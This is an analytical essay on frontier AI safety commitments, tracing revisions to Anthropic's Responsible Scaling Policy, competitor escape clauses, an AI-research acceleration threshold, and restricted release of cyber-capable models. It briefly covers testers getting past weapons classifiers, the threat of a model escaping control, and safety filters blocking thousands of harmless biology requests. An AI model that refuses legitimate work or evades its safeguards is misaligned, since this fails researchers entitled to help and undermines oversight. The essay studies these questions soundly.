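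The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people bind themselves, described a clinic in Denver where patients addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their addiction and leave it with the staff. A doctor might address the letter to his licensing board. If a random test found cocaine, the clinic mailed the letter. The arrangement worked because the patient did not run the test and could not get the letter back. An AI company's commitment is much weaker if the company tests its own models and can rewrite its promises.

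The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about Ulysses, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster later became more doubtful about applying the story to politics, because people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others. A company's promise has some of the same problem, because it restricts future directors and affects patients who never agreed to wait.

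### The case for discretion

People who write a rule early can misjudge what will matter. When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By early 2026, they could browse the web, run code and take many steps on their own.

Some of Anthropic's 2023 rules did not last long. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company first treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In 2024, it decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not require them. It had also required a full round of tests every three months, and found that this left its teams little time to improve the tests.

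Karnofsky admits in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment that today's commitments may look ill-conceived later, and that the most important risks may be ones nobody is discussing yet. He also thinks if-then commitments work best where people can prevent a single large catastrophe. For harms that build up through many small incidents, it may be better to watch for trouble and react.

Letting a company revise its rules allows it to correct mistakes, but also to escape promises. The two are hard to tell apart, because in both cases the company rewrites the rule and explains that circumstances have changed. Timing provides some evidence, since a change made years before the rule would apply is less suspicious than one made a week before.

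### The parts of an if-then commitment

Karnofsky works through one commitment about chemical and biological weapons in detail. Each of its parts can fail in a different way.

1. The capability. The commitment applies once a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Karnofsky leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, and a company could use that vagueness to argue that its model falls short.
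2. The test. Ideally, researchers would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they could make the weapon, but nobody can safely run that experiment. They could use a harmless pathogen instead, or have a human expert play the part of the AI to find out which steps novices need help with. Most tests simply ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be.
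3. The safeguard. The company may offer the model only where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. Testers try to get past the filters, but they can miss a way through. Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).
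4. The consequence. A company that cannot provide the safeguards should not release the model or even store it, and should probably pause development once it sees warning signs. This is so expensive that staff and investors may not believe the company would do it. They will then plan for a release, which makes stopping harder still.
5. Enforcement. Directors, staff and outside auditors can check whether the company keeps its word, and regulators might eventually do so too. Under a voluntary policy, however, the company usually chooses the auditors and decides what the results mean.
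6. The escape clause. The company may abandon the commitment if a developer that doesn't follow it is close to building a more capable model. In a tight race, that may be true most of the time, and the company itself judges how close the rival is.

Anthropic has already had trouble with the second part. Its explanation of version 3.0 of the RSP (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the work finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty about the risk gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

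### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. More capable models needed stricter safeguards. If the company could not meet the requirements for a level, it would pause the training of more powerful models, delay releasing new ones, or both. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and made clear that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

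Anthropic published nine versions in less than three years.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause or delay if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces tests chosen in advance with an argument that the model is far enough from a threshold; tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it reaches the current one |
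| 2.2 | May 2025 | Exempts more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrites the policy and ends the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April to May 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause; lets its trust request outside reviews; revises the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |

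Public reporting put some pressure on Anthropic. On its policy page, the company listed several ways it had fallen short during the first year. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company had also promised a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish that buffer. It considered the danger from these failures minimal, and it fixed some of them by loosening the rule. It extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer.

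Version 2.2 is harder to judge. In it, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. It said that the main danger at this level came from many users getting around the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. This is plausible, but the timing is also what one would expect from a company weakening a requirement it could not meet.

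The central promise remained in place through these changes until 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

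The reason it gives is a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can get the result they all want. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

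Anthropic had practical reasons too. Government action on AI safety had been slower than the company hoped in 2023, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards that more capable models would need also looked impossible for one company. Anthropic cites RAND, a research organisation, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose.

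Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If its case depends heavily on marginal risk, the company must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to encourage regulation, and the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the directors. For other reports, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the decision.

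Anthropic has therefore moved from a fixed rule towards weighing each case, though it still has to explain its reasoning publicly. The 2025 version would have required the board in the example to hold its model back until the filters were good enough, while version 3.0 would let it argue that the treatments were worth the risk.

### Whether restraint hands the lead to rivals

The argument about rivals is partly arithmetic. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are racing to build a dangerous system, and only the first to finish matters. The chance of a catastrophe is 4% if the careful company finishes first and 10% if the careless one does. A pause would halve the careful company's risk but make it less likely to finish first.

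| What the careful company does | Its own risk if it is first | Chance that it is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 4% | 80% | 5.2% |
| Pauses with a long lead | 2% | 75% | 4.0% |
| Pauses with a short lead | 2% | 40% | 6.8% |

Pausing lowers the total risk only if the careful company still has at least a 60% chance of being first. If the rival were equally careful, with a 4% risk of its own, pausing would help even with a short lead, reducing the total from 4% to 3.2%.

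The argument depends on the company being right about its own safety. If its risk is really 8% and a pause would cut it to 4%, the total risk is 8.4% if it continues and 7.6% if it pauses with a short lead. A company that believes it is much safer than it is will keep going when it should pause. Every developer has a motive to overestimate its own safety, and they can't all be more careful than their rivals.

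The calculation also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. A pause might lead a rival to relax, or convince a government that the danger is serious enough to regulate. Or it might only give the rival more customers. Karnofsky accepts that incomplete enforcement could put responsible developers at a disadvantage, but points out that most other ways of reducing AI risk have the same problem.

The risk of theft gives a leading company another reason for restraint. Thieves who steal its weights can run the model with few precautions, so careless rivals may gain when the company advances as well as when it drops out. Karnofsky makes much the same argument for better security.

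### The commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to the RSP contains Anthropic's remaining promises about delay. They concern "highly capable" models, which in version 3.4 means models that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it promises to delay |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to | To have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
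| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed the competitors' efforts to reduce risk | Yes, until it has matched them |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first two situations match the cases in the arithmetic where a pause helps most clearly, which are a long lead and careful rivals. The appendix contains no promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the board's situation in the example and may well be the most common one in a race. Even one competitor without a good safety argument rules out the second promise.

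The standard of evidence also limits these promises. Anthropic warns that it will often know too little to tell whether a situation applies, and will have to use its judgement. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so it would be hard to get clear evidence that nobody else is close. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to whoever runs the company at the time.

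Other developers have written the exception differently. In the 2024 policies that Karnofsky compares, OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and keep developing it only if that risk was "high" or below. Google DeepMind would pause work or add protocols if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready.

Both companies later added clauses about rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is less specific. It makes the company's adoption of the protocols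 depend partly on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than the escape clause in Karnofsky's example because it requires a release, not just a rival who is getting close. OpenAI starts with a requirement and lists the conditions for relaxing it, while Anthropic promises to delay only under certain conditions.

Such clauses can lead companies to lower their standards one after another. If one company lowers its standards because of a careless rival, a third can cite both to justify lowering its own. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival would slow this decline but not prevent it.

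### A promise that its author can rewrite

Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the RSP propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the board could change a rule on the day it was due to apply. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's stock market filing, the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust.

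A promise doesn't seem binding if its author can rewrite it at any time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy supports this objection, since Anthropic removed its best-known commitment before the hardest cases arrived. Anthropic openly acknowledged the change and explained that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had already given much of the reply in 2024. He described if-then commitments as experiments and prototypes, and warned against expecting voluntary ones to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. On his account, companies find out which rules are practical, and regulators then impose stricter rules than companies would choose. Changing a prototype would not mean that it had failed.

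The policy did have effects while it lasted. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built better classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and California, New York and the EU have since begun to require developers to publish their own. So a promise can do some good even if the company that made it can take it back, because staff prepare to keep it and others copy it. But if rivals copied the strict version, they may also copy the looser one.

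A company that wanted to bind itself more tightly could borrow from the Denver clinic. It could give an outside tester a contractual right to block a release, or deposit money with a third party that would give it away if the company broke its word. It could also delay every policy change by six months. The board could still correct a bad rule, but not in time for the model the company was about to release. However, the delay would keep a bad rule in force for half a year, and some patients would wait longer for treatment because of it.

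### Reaching a threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic reached a threshold in its policy for AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI could make all the other dangers arrive quickly. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate.

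The second alternative requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold. The definition has changed repeatedly, and Anthropic admits that the idea has been hard to define. In February, the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one.

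The company also had trouble assessing its position. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from numbers in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

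METR then examined the question inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks there, from August to October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

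| METR's question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About twice as fast; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| What does Anthropic's main index of capability show? | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| What happens under other ways of analysing the data? | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
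| What if the analysis includes other developers' models? | 1.4 times |
| How much of the current acceleration comes from AI? | Perhaps 80%, a tentative judgement |

The figure of 1.4 is a reason for caution. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies'. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the tasks mostly had clear answers, so the results may not apply to messier work. He also notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

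Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement.

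In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's findings with the wording of the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She argues that doubling the rate of progress takes far more than doubling the researchers' output:

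1. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall rate.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
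3. The easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more, perhaps ten times as much labour.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. Both figures are rough, but if they are even close to right, a company that notices an acceleration may have to respond much sooner than it expects.

### What Anthropic did next

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's stock market filings. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

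A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one describes a single model and the other describes the direction of the company's research.

Test scores show an acceleration only after researchers have built the faster models, so a company that waits for the scores will respond late. Acting on expectations can avoid that delay, but forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and METR lists Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the redacted evidence. The filing does not identify the models or give the size or timing of the acceleration the company expects.

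Reaching the threshold did not trigger a pause. Under version 3.4, it calls for a set of plans:

- ambitious research into protecting the company's systems from the most capable attackers;
- complete logs of important AI development work, which AI would search for threats from both people and AI systems;
- systematic checks of the models' behaviour and goals;
- internal testers who find more ways past the filters than all the outsiders in its established reward programmes for finding them;
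- reports on all of these, with outside review.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed its goal for internal testing on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that looks for ways to get past its biological weapons classifiers.

The 2025 version would have been stricter on paper. It also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research, but it required safeguards once that threshold was met. Anthropic had also promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It removed that promise less than nine months before announcing that it had met the new threshold. Anthropic says in the filing that it is still evaluating the implications. Version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December, when Anthropic last updated its policy page.

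It is also unclear whether the promises about competitors now apply, because they cover highly capable models and Anthropic has not named a model that meets that definition. If Anthropic expects to have one imminently, it would have to delay for safety reasons only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, or strong evidence that every competitor that will can make a good argument for safety.

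Someone who favours discretion could say that the policy worked. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so an automatic pause might have delayed useful research for little gain in safety. A supporter of precommitment would answer that the threshold is meant as an early warning about the next models, and that pausing only once a model is already dangerous would be too late.

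The company's incentives favour the second view. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A threshold designed to catch dangerous acceleration therefore applies to something the company is trying to achieve. Anthropic can still slow down, but doing so would go against its own plan.

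### Judging whether a commitment binds

A regulator or investor can put the following questions to any company's promise. The last column applies them to version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

| Question | Sign that the commitment binds | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Can people with the same evidence agree on whether the condition holds? | A measurable condition, chosen before the results | Partly; researchers disagreed about the research threshold |
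| What happens if nobody makes a decision? | Work stops until someone shows that it is safe | Work continues, except in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Who judges the evidence? | Someone who gains nothing from the release | Usually the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy |
| Can outsiders check the judgement? | They see the evidence before the release and can publish their view | A reviewer must see heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, but may comment after the decision |
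| How quickly can the company change the rule? | Too slowly to help the model it is about to release | A change can take effect on the day of publication |
| Who decides that a rival's behaviour excuses the company? | An outside body, using a stated test | Anthropic |
| What does the company lose by breaking its word? | More than it would gain from the release | Mainly its reputation and the trust of its staff, because the policy is voluntary |

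## Releasing models that help both attackers and defenders

Even a company that keeps its safety commitments has to decide who may use a finished model. The ability to find software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so the company can't release it to defenders alone, but it can make the model much easier for defenders to get.

### Degrees of access

| Access | Who gains | Who is exposed | Can the company reverse it? |
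|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer, and the public only through what the developer makes or repairs with it | The public, if the model escapes control or thieves steal it | Yes, unless the model has already escaped or leaked |
| Vetted organisations | Chosen defenders or laboratories, and their customers | Organisations left off the list, and everyone if a vetted user misuses the model | It can end access, but users keep what they have learnt |
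| General release with safeguards | Almost anyone with ordinary work to do | Anyone whom an attacker could harm by getting past the safeguards | It can withdraw the model, but can't undo earlier misuse |
| Downloadable weights | Everyone, including people who need privacy or low prices | Everyone, because users can remove the safeguards | No |

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the benefits of open weights. Users can run such a model privately, adapt it to their work and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change it. It can also be very cheap. At advertised prices, tasks that cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. That saving would help criminals as well as defenders such as a hospital's security team.

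A provider has more control over a model that stays on its own servers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, then suspended access to both and later restored it. Techzine reports that the company had received a directive from Washington to block access. But an attacker who has already used a model to find a flaw still knows about that flaw after the model is withdrawn.

### Mythos Preview and its successors

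In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that other developers would soon have similar models. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

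Under Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. The aim was to repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June.

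On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. Eighteen days later it released Claude Fable 5, which sends some risky requests to a weaker model. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same model, with limits on what Fable's users can do. Anthropic had been planning better safeguards since at least April, so the short gap doesn't prove that it lowered its standard.

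The company has kept this arrangement. In October, it created three levels of access for security professionals who apply for fewer restrictions. In November, it released Fable 5.2 to the public with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model. OpenAI chose a similar approach for its Astra model, which it planned to release broadly while limiting the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

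### Whether defenders got a head start

Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start only if the model is better than what attackers already have. Ho (2026) reviews the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. He finds that Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to exploit security flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much the model helped find flaws in practice, because organisations also began spending much more on looking for them.

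Some security professionals thought the alarm over Mythos went too far. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, calls the model a real technical advance but says the known facts about its use in the field don't justify the alarm. AISI found that Mythos Preview could exploit poorly defended systems, but the simulated networks it tested the model on had no active defenders, so the tests don't show how the model would do against a well-protected company.

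Defenders also have to repair flaws before attackers catch up, and they have found more flaws to repair. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

Repairs went well at some large organisations. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Progress was slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

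The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and published 7,349 of them. Removing duplicates and withdrawn entries left 5,276, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The ledger listed 217 of these as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers.

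The ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November. At that rate, maintainers would need almost 50 years to work through the 4,866 reports. That overstates the time needed because the ledger omits some repairs. VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about 63 a month. Even if maintainers fixed that many each month, clearing the backlog would take more than six years.

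Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software. If Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly repairs a flaw in its own product, the ledger doesn't count it. Project Glasswing may therefore have protected large companies much better than the ledger suggests, while leaving volunteer projects behind.

The quality of the reports also varied. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 reports and rejected 19 because they weren't security flaws. He confirmed six, all of low severity. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) found no false alarms among the 372 reports received about radare2, a program for analysing software. One person maintains radare2 as a hobby, and its security policy calls for fixing known flaws within 24 hours.

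AI can help repair software flaws, but so far it is less reliable at repairing them than at finding them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six difficult flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely fixed a flaw fully without changing how the program behaved, so skilled engineers still had to check their work. Publishing a repair can also help attackers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) shows that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox repairs into working attacks before users received the update.

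VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two (0.45%) of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean that owners repaired the flaws in time, that most were of little use to attackers, or that some attacks have gone unnoticed. We can't tell from this figure how many attacks the restriction prevented.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

The head start shrinks when anyone can download a model with similar skills.

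| Source | Model compared with the closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | GLM-5.3, on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on general ability | 93 days |
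| AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three new simulated networks | About 5 months, from the release of Mythos 5 to that of Kimi's weights |

These figures measure different things, and progress can be sudden. In an earlier test by the US standards agency NIST, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's successor then matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks.

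Defenders therefore had at most about seven months between the restriction of Mythos Preview in April and the release of a comparable open-weight model in November. In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

How much such a lead helps depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. Suppose they know of 10,000 serious flaws and have a six-month lead. If they repair 1,000 a month, 4,000 remain when attackers catch up. If they repair 100 a month, 9,400 remain. Doubling the lead would help as much as doubling the repair rate, but Anthropic can more easily pay for more repair work, since it can't stop other developers from releasing similar models. It donated $4 million to open-source security organisations at the launch, a small sum compared with the $100 million in credits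 for using the model.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) doubts that the restriction prevented a disaster. He had argued that if Mythos had come out with open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden collapse. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considers about as capable as Mythos, had been available for over a month without much visible harm. A wave of serious flaws in October then made him less confident.

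GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of his claim because it came out after defenders had spent months repairing software with Mythos Preview. An open release of Mythos Preview in April would have given it to attackers and defenders at the same time. The lack of a disaster could mean that the restriction worked or that the danger was never so large.

### Why biology may need a different rule

Defenders with a six-month head start can protect a great deal of software, but six months may be too short to develop and distribute a medicine. Software owners can often fix flaws quickly. Anthropic reports that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Even the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 took most of a year to develop and test, and health workers then had to vaccinate people one by one.

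Errors are also easier to correct in cybersecurity. Suppose a company expects general release of a model to prevent $3 billion of damage a year and cause $2 billion. If monitoring shows after three months that the model is causing damage at a rate of $4 billion a year, the release has done about $250 million of net damage. The company can then restrict access and use what it learnt to decide better about the next model. Weighing benefits against risks works reasonably well here because people get frequent evidence and can usually recover from the losses.

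A company can't learn in this way about an attack that starts an epidemic, because the first clear evidence could be millions of deaths. This is the main reason to set a fixed limit on help with biological weapons, such as a capability threshold, and to keep it even for a particularly useful model.

A fixed limit on help with weapons would still let the board give the model to vetted laboratories. Opponents of the limit can reply that any useful restriction on biology will also block some harmless work and so hurt patients. That harm is a reason to define the forbidden help narrowly.

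A cyberattack that disabled hospitals and power supplies in many countries at once could kill people before anyone repaired the systems, and self-spreading software might be hard to stop. A regulator could therefore weigh benefits and risks for most cybersecurity uses, but set a fixed limit for models that could carry out attacks on that scale.

### The cryptography findings

A company that keeps a model private sometimes still has to decide whether to release what the model has found. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a normal software patch would not remove them.

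The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to publish and when. They didn't name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, but urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies will switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

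They could have published more or less:

| What the companies publish | How it helps defenders | How it helps attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only people the companies tell privately can prepare | Not at all |
| That weaknesses exist | Everyone has a reason to switch sooner | They learn that a search could succeed |
| The affected algorithms | Owners can replace the most exposed systems first | They know where to search |
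| The methods | Other researchers can check the findings and look for related weaknesses | They may be able to build an attack |

The companies chose the option in the second row and included advice on what to do. This is a sensible compromise because owners can follow the advice without knowing the details. Secrecy alone would probably not have worked for long, since two companies had already found weaknesses independently and others could do the same. Waiting also gives attackers more time to copy encrypted messages. They may be able to read those copies after learning how to break the encryption, and no later repair can prevent that.

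The compromise still left people unsure how serious the threat was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two official notices from 2 December. In one, three US agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) takes the joint statement as a strong sign that encryption is not about to collapse, but outsiders can't check this without the details.

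Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither finding affected a system in use, so publication helped researchers without putting the public at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because organisations were already replacing their cryptography. The December findings make that replacement more urgent.

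### Who gets refused and who chooses

Safeguards also block legitimate work. Suppose a model receives a million requests about biology, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that stops 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the others will block 95 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Researchers may lose time or turn to an open-weight model with no safeguards. Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced such false alarms.

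Vetted access can help these researchers, but large organisations will usually find it easier to prove who they are and meet security requirements. A student, an independent researcher or a small hospital abroad may have equally good reasons to use the model. The first Glasswing partners included several of the world's richest technology companies, which could search their own products for flaws months before smaller competitors.

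Restricting access also gives power to the companies that control it. They decide which defenders get the best tools, how much to charge them and which discoveries the public hears about. The Rupture Brief notes that in the cryptography case, two companies and the officials they consult know about weaknesses that could affect almost everyone. Their secrecy may be justified, but it makes their decisions hard to challenge.

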